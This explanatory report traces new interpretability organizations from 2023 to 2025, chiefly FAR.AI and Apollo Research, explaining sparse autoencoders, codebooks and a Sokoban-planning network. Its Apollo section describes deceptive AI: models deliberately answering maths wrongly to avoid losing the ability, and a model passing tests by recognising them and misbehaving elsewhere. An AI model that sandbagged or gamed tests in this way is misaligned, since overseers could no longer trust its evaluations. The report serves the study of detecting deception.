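# New interpretability organizations and startups, 2023 to 2025

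## Interpretability research before 2023 and the terms used here

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current AI. Training adjusts a network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs are right. Because no programmer writes the network's behaviour line by line, no one has a description of how it works, and interpretability researchers try to supply one. Until 2023 most of them worked at a few AI companies and in universities. Independent organizations then took up the work, some funded by grants (Apollo Research, FAR.AI, Transluce) and others by investors (Goodfire).

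Much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability, which means explaining a network's behaviour by its internal computations, not only by its inputs and outputs. Chris Olah coined the term in 2020, while at OpenAI. He has compared a trained network to a compiled program whose source code never existed, including in a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. The term has since become looser, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of it, the broadest of which covers the whole field.

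### Four concepts on three neurons

A neuron in an artificial network takes in numbers and outputs one number. The number it outputs for a given input is its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its outputs to later ones. The list of numbers that a whole layer outputs is also called an activation.

Take a layer of three neurons in a language model, and suppose that it has to keep track of four properties of a text. Each property, when present, adds a fixed pattern to the layer's activation:

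- French: (1, 1, 1)
- a legal term: (1, −1, −1)
- a date: (−1, 1, −1)
- computer code: (−1, −1, 1)

Each of these activation patterns represents one concept and is called a feature. A feature is also a direction in three-dimensional space. No neuron is specific to one concept. Neuron 1's activation rises for French and for legal terms, so a researcher who watched only that neuron would see it respond to an odd mixture of texts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

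The information is still there. We can check for French if we multiply the activation and the French pattern entry by entry, add the three results and divide by three. The same method works for the other concepts.

| The text contains | Activation | French | Legal | Date | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| French, legal term | (2, 0, 0) | 2/3 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
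| French, legal term, date | (1, 1, −1) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 |
| all four | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only French is present, the other three readings are −1/3 instead of 0. This error is called interference, and setting negative readings to zero removes it. A French contract gives the right two concepts, but at two thirds of their strength. When all four concepts are present, their patterns cancel, and the layer's output is the same as for a text with none of them. So the scheme works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

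Superposition is the hypothesis that real networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. Three neurons have room for only three patterns at right angles to one another, so a fourth must overlap with at least one of them. Larger layers can fit far more patterns with little overlap because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The overlap causes the interference shown in the table. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a nonlinear decoder can suppress small, rare interference, but it also shrinks the values it should preserve.

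Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, trained very small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Language is a good candidate for this kind of packing because many of its features are rare. Olah gave his own name as an example, since a model may have information about him even though his name might appear only once in a hundred million words or word fragments.

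None of this proves that large language models work the same way. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they offered three working definitions of a feature without committing to any. A researcher at Goodfire disputed the hypothesis outright in 2026. In 2022, though, superposition was the problem that many in the field most wanted to solve. Olah wanted to solve it for safety reasons. He hoped that researchers could one day show that a model contains no feature that would lead it to deliberately do some harmful thing, which would require a full list of the model's features.

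### Finding, reading and changing features

Unlike the four patterns in the example, the patterns in a real model are not known in advance. Researchers search for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to express the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give a simple version. They run a language model over text and record one layer's activation, x, again and again. The autoencoder's first half turns each x into a list of coefficients, c, one for every feature on its list, and sets negative values to zero. Its second half multiplies each feature's pattern by its coefficient and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction, x̂. Training then changes the patterns, and with them the coefficients, so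 as to lower this loss:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the original and the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the coefficients multiplied by α, a number the researcher chooses.

The second term, the penalty, is needed because different coefficients can reconstruct the same activation equally well. Suppose a French text has activation (1, 1, 1), and an autoencoder has already found the four patterns. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), meaning one part French and nothing else, reconstruct the activation perfectly. So do (2, 1, 1, 1), because the four patterns add up to zero. With α = 0.6, the penalty is 0.6 for the first set and 3 for the second, so training favours the first, which is the one a person would call correct.

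The penalty also makes the reconstruction less accurate. At α = 0.6, the loss is lowest with a French coefficient of 0.9, a little below the true value. At α = 6, the loss is lowest when every coefficient is zero, and the autoencoder explains nothing. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same trade-off in real models: a high α loses information, while a low one leaves too many features active to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues hold every pattern at a fixed length, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the patterns longer and the coefficients smaller. Later work has changed the details, but *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses a training loss with a reconstruction term and a sparsity term.

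An SAE does not label the features it finds. To label them, Cunningham and colleagues showed a language model texts on which a feature was active, asked it to describe the feature, and then had it use that description to predict the feature's activation on other texts. They scored each feature by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. On average, SAE features scored better than single neurons, though the advantage nearly vanished by the last layer of the model being studied. Individual scores were modest, with 0.55 for a feature described as words beginning with "w", 0.19 for one described as legal terms, and slightly below zero for one described as "actions performed by a subject or object", so a label on an SAE feature is a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list other problems, including features that never activate, duplicate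 features, and feature lists that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

A researcher who wants to detect a single concept or behaviour can use a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. To build one for French, the researcher collects texts that are and are not in French, records the activations, and fits a rule that separates the two groups. In the example, the rule might be "the average of the three neurons is above 0.5". French alone gives 1 and a French contract gives 2/3, so both pass, while an English legal term gives −1/3 and fails. A French contract with a date gives only 1/3, so the probe misses it. Unlike an SAE, a probe needs labelled examples, and the researcher must know in advance what to look for.

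Language researchers began using probes in about 2016, and critics soon showed that some probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from trained networks, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount. Even a sound probe shows only that information is present, not whether the model uses it. Researchers still use probes, and Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become "a big convert" to them.

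Steering changes a model's behaviour by raising or lowering chosen features while the model runs. For example, adding the French pattern to the activation for an English legal text, (1, −1, −1), gives (2, 0, 0), the same activation a French legal text would have produced. If later layers use that feature, the output should shift towards French. Raising neuron 1 alone would be less precise, because it pushes both French and legal up and the other two concepts down. Steering is also a test, because if changing a supposed French feature does nothing to the output, something is wrong with the label or the theory.

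### Who did this work at the end of 2022

By 2016, university researchers in language processing were publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar. In 2018 they founded a workshop, BlackboxNLP, which quickly became one of the most popular in their discipline. The mechanistic school developed later and separately, starting with a series of posts on image models that Olah and others published at OpenAI between March 2020 and April 2021. Several of these researchers then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits Olah as one of the first to attempt a systematic research programme of this kind, and says that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influenced his account. Saphra and Wiegreffe collect complaints from members of the older community that the newcomers were rediscovering known methods. This was easy to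 do because, until mid-2023, the newcomers mostly wrote on blogs and forums that academics did not read.

Conjecture's survey *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (November 2022) lists five organizations with researchers in the field: Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research and Conjecture. The first three develop large models. Redwood was a small research nonprofit, and Conjecture was a London start-up. University groups and a growing number of people working alone also did mechanistic interpretability research.

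Nobody seems to have counted paid interpretability posts separately. The closest count is Stephen McAleese's September 2022 estimate for all technical AI safety research, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). He put DeepMind and OpenAI at 20 full-time researchers each, Anthropic at 15, Redwood at 12 and Conjecture at 10. Only some of these 77 people can have worked on interpretability. The figures are also rough. McAleese's range for DeepMind runs from 5 to 60, and he marked the Anthropic figure as low confidence. His total for technical safety was 277, with a range of 99 to 558. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, published in January 2023, combined three estimates. One of them had a mean of 267, but it reused McAleese's figures with minor changes to his categories, so it does not independently confirm his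 total.

A reasonable guess is that the five groups had a few dozen paid interpretability posts. This excludes academics who studied language models for reasons unrelated to existential risk, whom McAleese did not set out to count. His later dataset, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), also suggests that the field was small. Of the ten organizations it lists under interpretability, only three existed by the end of 2022: Anthropic and the academic groups of Max Tegmark and David Bau.

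### Working from outside

A newcomer without a research position could still do real research, unlike in fields such as particle physics. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues were tiny, and the code to reproduce some of the results ran in an online notebook. Olah told an audience in February 2023 that superposition was open to research "without access to lots of compute". He also said the work is easier than neuroscience because researchers can record every neuron without harming the network, know every connection, and can give a colleague an exact copy of the network.

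Steering a model or training an SAE on it requires a copy of its weights, which a chat window does not provide. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on two such models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose names give their size in millions of parameters. The layers they studied produce lists of 512 and 1,024 numbers, and about 7 million recorded activations were enough for one experiment. None of the researchers listed Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind as an affiliation. Their affiliations included EleutherAI (an open research group), MATS (a training programme for newcomers) and the new Apollo Research.

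The drawback of studying small models is that people worry about the large ones. Redwood used the term "streetlight interpretability" for research that picks whatever seems easiest to interpret, after the man who searches for his keys where the light is good. Conjecture added that there was hardly any decent software for looking inside models. Outsiders could develop methods and test hypotheses, but they could not inspect the most capable systems unless a developer gave them access.

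The reasons for wanting interpretability organizations outside the developers were partly practical and partly a matter of distrust. Conjecture, which was itself recruiting at the time, described a surge in independent researchers and suggested that organizations hire more of them. It also thought that waiting for researchers to advance through academia was a poor plan if powerful AI was close. Conjecture also reported a fear of "safety washing", in which a developer uses thin interpretability results to oversell the safety of a dangerous model. Its post does not call for independent inspectors, but this fear is a reason to want them, because a company that sells a model has an interest in what an examination of it finds, and an outside examiner may not share that interest.

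Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability by 2024, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. This report uses three terms for how organizations are set up. A 501(c)(3) nonprofit is a US tax-exempt charity, which has no owners and cannot distribute profit. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that receives and administers money for a project that lacks charitable status. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter requires its directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests.

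Start-ups sell shares to investors in successive rounds. The seed round comes first, often when the company has little more than its founders and a plan. Series A usually follows once the company has a product or early results, and Series B typically pays for expansion.

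## Interpretability at FAR.AI from 2022

FAR.AI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that researches AI safety, runs events and makes grants. It gives its founding date as July 2022 and lists Adam Gleave, its chief executive, and Karl Berzins, its president, as co-founders. Gleave completed a PhD at UC Berkeley under Stuart Russell in 2022 and had earlier worked at DeepMind. The organization began as the Fund for Alignment Research. The researchers Ethan Perez, Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi led it at its launch, according to *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research*. The name was in use by October 2021, when Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, granted $425,800 to a Fund for Alignment Research under Perez, who planned to hire four engineers.

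The founders wanted to speed up other people's research and give newcomers a way into the field. FAR would hire engineers and junior researchers to work on more senior researchers' projects. In July 2022 it had the equivalent of six full-time staff, according to its job advertisement *Operations Manager* (2022), and most of their work supported the agendas of the four leaders. Pour, in *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave (CEO, FAR AI)*, describes FAR's niche as research that needs too many resources for academia but is not ready for commercialisation.

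FAR.AI did not specialise in interpretability. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) contrasts its "diverse portfolio of projects" with other safety labs that bet on a single direction. By December 2023 it had 12 full-time staff and 13 papers, which it sorted under robustness, value alignment and model evaluations. Interpretability was not a heading, but it was useful for the other work. FAR.AI's researchers had found an attack that makes superhuman Go programs blunder, and *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso and others were starting to study the internals of such programs to find the cause. They hoped to repair the programs by editing them by hand, training them further or changing their design.

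### The grants

Open Philanthropy made two grants to FAR.AI specifically for interpretability, both to support work with Alex Tamkin, a Stanford researcher who held an Open Philanthropy fellowship. The first, in December 2022, was for $50,000. The second provided $100,000 to develop a more interpretable alternative to the transformer, the network design behind leading language models. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Interpretability Research*, a copy of the funder's record, dates the second grant to March 2023.

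These were small sums beside the funder's other grants to FAR.AI, of which the table lists a selection.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | $425,800 | Language model misalignment (Perez) |
| August 2022 | $463,693 | Language model misalignment (Perez) |
| December 2022 | $625,000 | General support |
| December 2022 | $50,000 | Interpretability (Tamkin) |
| March 2023 | $100,000 | Interpretable architecture (Tamkin) |
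| April 2024 | $2,160,000 | General support, over three years |
| April 2025 | $6,650,000 | Events and field-building, over two years |
| September 2025 | $28,675,000 | Research team, fellowships and governance team, over three years |

The September 2025 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, which reproduces the funder's description of the grant. The two interpretability grants together equal about 0.5% of that figure. They understate FAR.AI's interpretability spending, because general support could also pay for that work.

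In January 2026 FAR.AI announced funding commitments of "over $30 million" for 2025, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund as principal supporters, but did not say how much each had committed. Adding the September grant to this total would be a mistake, because FAR.AI's plans for more researchers, a governance division and a fellowship programme match the purposes of that grant. Its plan for more events matches the April grant, which Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* confirms.

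The April and September grants alone total $35.3 million, so either FAR.AI's "over $30 million" is a conservative figure for a larger total, or FAR.AI left out part of the multi-year money. Either way, Coefficient Giving almost certainly supplied most of the reported funding.

### Codebook features

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) modified a model to make its activations easier to decompose, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to separate overlapping features without changing the model. Mohammad Taufeeque worked at FAR.AI and Noah Goodman at Stanford. The paper probably came out of the collaboration that Open Philanthropy funded, though its acknowledgements mention only Tamkin's fellowship, not the two grants.

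A codebook is a learned list of activation patterns, which Tamkin and colleagues call codes. They insert one after a part of the network. When that part produces an activation a, the codebook compares it with each code c:

sim(a, c) = (a · c) / (‖a‖ ‖c‖)

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The codebook selects the k most similar codes, adds them up and passes on the sum in place of a, so anything the sum does not capture is lost. A code is either on or off, whereas an SAE feature can be active to any degree.

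The four patterns from the three-neuron example can serve as a codebook. A French contract has activation (2, 0, 0). Its similarity is 0.58 to the French code and to the legal code, and −0.58 to the other two. With k = 2, the codebook adds the French and legal codes and reproduces (2, 0, 0) exactly. With k = 1, it must drop one of them. But with k = 2, it must also add a second code to a plain French text, (1, 1, 1), which the French code already matches exactly. If it adds the legal code, later layers receive the activation of a French contract.

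The model therefore has to adapt to its codebooks. Tamkin and colleagues start with a trained model, insert the codebooks and train it further on this loss:

L = L_LM + λ L_MSE

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or word fragment). The second is the squared distance between each activation and its replacement, and λ is a weight, which they set to 1. Without the second term, the codes could grow and make training unstable, because cosine similarity ignores length. Training the codes while keeping the rest of the model fixed gave much worse results.

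Adding codebooks made the models less accurate. The largest model, which had 410 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia articles, predicted the next token correctly 50.52% of the time without codebooks. With codebooks on its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and k = 8, it scored 46.68%. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters scored 46.75%, so the codebooks reduced accuracy about as much as switching to a model less than half the size. Tamkin and colleagues call the degradation modest. Raising k to 64 brought accuracy back up to 48.44%. In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, the drop at k = 8 was only about 1.4 percentage points.

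In return, the researchers could change the model's behaviour by switching codes. To write about football, for instance, they looked for codes that were active through most of a text about football, and then forced them on while the model wrote. They tried replacing one code in each affected codebook with the football code, and then replacing all eight. A simple word-based classifier counted how often the Wikipedia model mentioned the topic:

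| Topic | Unchanged | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 2.5% | 55% | 75% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| Movie | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% |
| Song | 20% | 32.5% | 85% |

This is real control, but over a fairly easy property. The classifier did not measure the quality of the writing, and Tamkin and colleagues left sentiment, style and logical flow to later work.

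They also built an artificial task in which they knew the right features in advance. A program moves at random among 100 numbered states, each with ten permitted successors, and a small network learns to continue the sequence of digits. Some codes stood for a single state and identified it with 97.1% precision on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neuron. Others stood for one of 686 combinations of a state and the digit that follows it. The layer has only 128 neurons, so the codebook was separating features in superposition. When the researchers swapped one state's code for another's across several layers, the network's predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the new state.

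That result comes from the strictest version, with k = 1 throughout the network. Without intervention, this version made a permitted move only 63.65% of the time, compared with 96.77% for the original network. At k = 128 the figure rose to 95.82%, but a researcher would have 128 active codes to interpret at each point instead of one.

I think the more serious limitation is that codebooks explain only the retrained model, so someone who used them to examine a model that a company has already released would be studying a different and somewhat weaker one.

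### A Sokoban player that plans

Taufeeque and Garriga-Alonso were also among the FAR.AI researchers who studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable, and good play requires looking ahead.

The network's design comes from a 2019 paper by Arthur Guez and colleagues, who argued that it plans, based on evidence that it solves more levels when it has extra time. The network has three layers, which it runs three times per move, and only 1.29 million parameters. It learns by trial and error from rewards, such as +10 for finishing a level and −0.1 for every step, and isn't programmed to plan.

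Safety researchers use the term mesa-optimizer for a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They care about planning in neural networks because such a system might have learned a different goal from the one its training rewarded. A small network that plans would let them practise finding plans and goals inside a system.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They count a network as representing a plan only if a simple probe can read the plan from the network's activations and editing those activations to change the plan also changes what the network does.

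To read the plan, they trained a probe that predicts, for each square of the grid, which way a box will next move from there, if at all. The probe uses only the 192 numbers that the network stores for that square. The predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows. The probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

To change the plan, they edited the numbers for a square. Let h be the activation, p the probe's weights for "up", and h · p the probe's score for "up". The edit is:

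h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h · p)

If the score is 4 and the researchers choose α = 30, the edit makes the smallest change that raises the score to 30, by adding a multiple of p. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. On average, 49.3% of these edits changed the network's action as intended. In many of the failures, the intended push would have left a box stuck, and the network avoided it despite the edit. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping a box, the success rate was 82.5%.

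A second probe, for the player's own movements, shows why they required both conditions. It predicted quite well, with an F1 score (which combines precision with the share of cases found) of 72.3 out of 100, compared with 86.4 for the box probe. But editing along it worked only 7.1% of the time on average.

The network also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that it does this to gain time to compute. It mostly circles early in a level, when its plan is still poor, and the plan improves faster while it circles than at comparable moments. When the researchers gave the network six extra rounds of computation before its first move, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

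They then replaced the network's output stage with probes so that it could play on boards larger than the 10 × 10 ones it had trained on. It solved 64 of 484 levels (13%) that were larger in both dimensions. They call the representations robust, which seems generous given that success rate, but any success at this size shows that what the network learned generalizes beyond 10 × 10 boards.

### How the network builds its plan

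The first study did not settle whether the network searches, that is, whether it compares several possible plans and chooses one. Taufeeque and colleagues thought, with low confidence, that it does not. The second study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), gives a more detailed answer without using the probe.

Half of the 192 numbers that the network stores for each square make up its hidden state, which has 96 channels with one number per square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 as path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will go right. To test the labels, they erased what the channels had carried over from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and doing it to the other 37 lowered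 it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

Directly editing the box channels redirected the network in 86.3% of cases. This is only slightly better than the old probe's 82.5%, and the margins of error overlap. For the player's own movements, the gain was much larger, from 20.7% to 53.2%.

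Because the plan is written in these channels, the researchers could find the weights that build it. In a row of squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 4, the network first marks "right" on square 1, where the box stands, and on square 3, next to the target. Another set of weights copies each mark to the neighbouring square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the marks meet on square 2 and form a path. A wall in the way produces a negative number, which the same weights carry back along the path until the path fades. If two directions are marked on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one remains.

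Two interventions support this account. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one within a few steps. After the researchers removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the copying weights by 1.4, the network could hold longer paths together and solved a 40 × 40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues claim in the 2025 paper that this settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. Whether it does depends on how strictly "mesa-optimizer" is defined. The network keeps competing paths and chooses between them, which the first study had not found. It is less clear whether the network also has a goal of its own. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the numbers in the path channels as estimates of how good each move is, but they acknowledge that these numbers do not reflect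 the disadvantage of a longer path. The network tends to take the shorter route simply because a shorter path connects first.

The description is also incomplete, because nobody could label 21 of the channels. But the main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks that the team trained separately. Sokoban is a favourable case. Unlike in a language model, a researcher knows where to look for a plan, because each square of the board has its own place in the network's memory.

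### Interpretability at FAR.AI today

FAR.AI now calls itself an "AI security research and adoption non-profit". It also tests models for developers before release and advises governments. In its January 2026 announcement, it listed interpretability among its past achievements, but its plans for new research were on robustness, deception and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. It also plans fellowships for more than 20 people a year as a general route into AI safety.

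FAR.AI still does some interpretability work, mostly to detect deception. It has studied what happens when developers train models with lie detectors, which matters for a dispute covered later. In February 2026 it brought about 25 researchers to San Francisco for a workshop on detecting and preventing AI deception, and it files its account of the event partly under interpretability. *All Publications* still lists the first Sokoban study, dated December 2025 and labeled "Mechanistic Interpretability".

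FAR.AI also funds outside researchers from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant. The projects listed in *Grantmaking* include one by Nicholas Tomlin at UC Berkeley that aims to explain the decisions of superhuman chess and Go programs.

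## Apollo Research and the detection of deception from 2023

Apollo Research announced its launch in London on 29 May 2023, with interpretability as one of its two research programmes. In its founding statement, Apollo Research (2023) set out to detect deception by AI models, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but has others and hides this from the people who oversee it. The group regarded such deception as a crucial part of many scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe.

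The interpretability programme worked on superposition, and the other programme developed behavioural tests, usually called evaluations, in which researchers put a model in a situation and record what it does. According to a 2023 Apollo Research hiring post, Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun led the interpretability work, with advice from Lee Sharkey, the chief strategy officer. Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer led the evaluations, with advice from Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive. Apollo wanted to use both kinds of research to audit advanced models for their developers and to advise governments.

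### Could a deceptive model pass every test?

In *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, a funding application from mid-2023, Apollo Research wrote that it combined the two programmes because a sufficiently advanced deceptive AI "could fool all behavioral tests".

Suppose a model has a goal its developers would reject, expects them to retrain it if they find out, and can tell a test from ordinary use. Its best strategy is to behave well in tests and pursue its goal elsewhere. A model with no hidden goal also behaves well in tests, so more tests of the same kind won't distinguish the two. But they act differently outside the tests, so something inside them must differ, and someone who could read their internals might find it.

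This reasoning depends heavily on how well the model recognises tests. Suppose a deceptive model notices 90% of them and misbehaves in the rest. Over 50 independent tests, the chance that it notices every one is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so researchers would almost certainly catch it. If it notices 99.9% of tests, the chance is about 95%. A model that recognises tests less reliably could still pass by behaving well whenever it is in doubt, but then it would also behave well in much of its ordinary use.

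The models of 2024 were not that good at hiding deception. In September 2025, Hobbhahn described one of Apollo's experiments to Rob Wiblin. As the models worked, they could discover that researchers would remove their mathematical ability if they scored too well, and some then gave wrong answers on purpose. An ordinary behavioural test was enough to detect this because the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they wrote out before answering, was readable and showed them working out how many questions to get wrong.

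A joint study with OpenAI in 2025 came closer to the situation Apollo had feared. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow rules against lying and other covert misbehaviour. Covert rule violations fell by about 97%, but the share of cases in which o3 wrote that it might be in a test of its alignment rose from about 2% to about 4%. Both shares are probably undercounts, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Hobbhahn thought that awareness of being tested explained some of the improvement, though probably the smaller part. He told Wiblin that if a model recognises every test, "you can't trust the numbers anymore". Apollo acknowledges in *Scheming research* that models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates its results.

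The premise of the argument has therefore become more plausible since 2023, but its conclusion, that someone must examine the model's internals, is still too strong. The internals of an honest and a deceptive model might differ in ways that nobody can read. Evan Hubinger, who helped fund Apollo, also worried that a small lab would struggle to get access to the most advanced models. Developers could instead restrict what a model can do so that it cannot cause serious harm even if it is deceptive. In December 2024, Apollo planned to start designing and testing such restrictions around the second quarter of 2025.

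By 2025 Hobbhahn was taking a more modest position, that developers should use many unrelated detection methods, including reading chains of thought, behavioural tests, probes and other kinds of interpretability, and keep some of them out of training. A model would then have to fool methods it had not been trained against. He said the field was very far from having such a set of methods.

### Early funding and the change of legal form

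Apollo began without its own charitable status, under the fiscal sponsorship of Rethink Priorities, a US nonprofit. Its founding statement estimated that it could make good use of another $4–6 million. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy gave it $1,535,480 for startup costs. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) describes Apollo as focusing on interpretability and on detecting whether models are deceptive. A later Open Philanthropy grant of $2,178,700 for general support brought the total for the two grants to about $3.7 million.

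In mid-2023, Apollo Research applied for about $600,000 to hire three more researchers or engineers. It posted the application on Manifund, a website where people with their own grant budgets discuss applications in public. Apollo told donors there that it also had about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from others. Together with the Open Philanthropy grant, this money would pay the existing team for about a year. Hubinger and Tristan Hume decided to give a total of $300,000. Hubinger disclosed that he had mentored Hobbhahn.

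Several commenters worried that Apollo would grow too fast. Apollo answered that it lacked people to run experiments, not ideas, and that it could always pause hiring. It expected to have 15 to 30 staff by June 2024 if it raised enough money. Apollo Research (2024) reported after its first year that it had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. Fundraising had taken its leaders much more time than they expected, and some candidates had taken jobs in industry because Apollo could not match the pay or make firm offers quickly enough. In 2023 it had estimated that its salaries were between a tenth and a half of those at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

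Apollo told the Manifund donors that it planned to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) within a year, partly so that it could take money from investors who shared its aims. One donor, Marcus Abramovitch, said he would prefer a nonprofit to a company that sold audits. The change took about two and a half years. In the last quarter of 2024, a separate entity, the Apollo Research AI Foundation, gained nonprofit status in the US, and Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) announced that Apollo would leave its fiscal sponsor in early 2025. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced the move from its sponsor into a PBC.

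Apollo justified the move by citing growing demand for its research and evaluations, which it did not think a nonprofit could meet at scale. The investment firm 50Y led a seed round to pay for a new product team, but Apollo did not disclose the round's size. The company paid for the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. It reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for directors who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. These directors are supposed to be independent of the company and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who was already an official adviser to Apollo in April 2024.

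Apollo Research is "now a Public Benefit Corporation", according to its *About Apollo*. The nonprofit's future was still undecided in January 2026, though Apollo intended to spend its remaining funds on the original mission. Philanthropy was to continue funding part of the research and governance work.

### Training sparse autoencoders on the output

Apollo's first major interpretability method changed how researchers train an SAE. The standard goal is to reconstruct a layer's activation accurately. This can be the wrong goal, because an activation may contain patterns that the rest of the network hardly uses. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) argues that an SAE uses its limited set of features on such patterns and may describe the data better than it describes the network.

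Their alternative runs the rest of the model on the reconstruction. The model processes a text up to the chosen layer, the SAE replaces the activation there, and the later layers continue from the replacement to a prediction, ŷ. The researchers compare this with the original prediction, y. With the sparsity penalty from the standard SAE, the loss is:

L = KL(ŷ, y) + α‖c‖₁

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the model's next-token probabilities are unchanged. The model's own weights stay fixed, whereas the codebook method that FAR.AI worked on retrains the model.

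In the three-neuron example, a text that contains only a date has the activation (−1, 1, −1). With α = 0.6, a standard SAE has a reconstruction error of 3 if it leaves the date out, but a penalty of only 0.6 if it includes the date at full strength, so it learns a date feature. If no later layer uses the date, the prediction is the same with or without the feature. The new loss is then 0.6 with it and zero without it, so training drops the feature.

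But matching the output leaves open how the model arrives at it. The replacement could lead the later layers to the same prediction by a different route, and an explanation of that route would not be an explanation of the original model. Braun and colleagues therefore tested another version, which also compares the activations in the later layers:

L = KL(ŷ, y) + α‖c‖₁ + (β / (N − n)) Σₖ ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖²

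Here N is the number of layers, n is the layer with the SAE, and the sum runs over the layers after it. The number β sets how much the route through those later layers matters.

They trained all three types on GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model whose layers pass on lists of 768 numbers. Each SAE started with 46,080 features and learned from 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. To compare them, the researchers chose one SAE of each type, all from the same layer and with similar effects on the model's accuracy:

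| SAE | Features active at once, on average | Features in use overall | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The unmodified model's prediction loss was 3.139, so each SAE raised it by about 4–5%. The SAE trained only on the output needed well under half as many active features as the standard one. But as the researchers had suspected, it moved the model's activations in later layers much further from their original values. Adding the error in those layers to the training loss mostly solved this problem and kept most of the reduction in active features. The resulting features were at least as easy to interpret as the standard ones.

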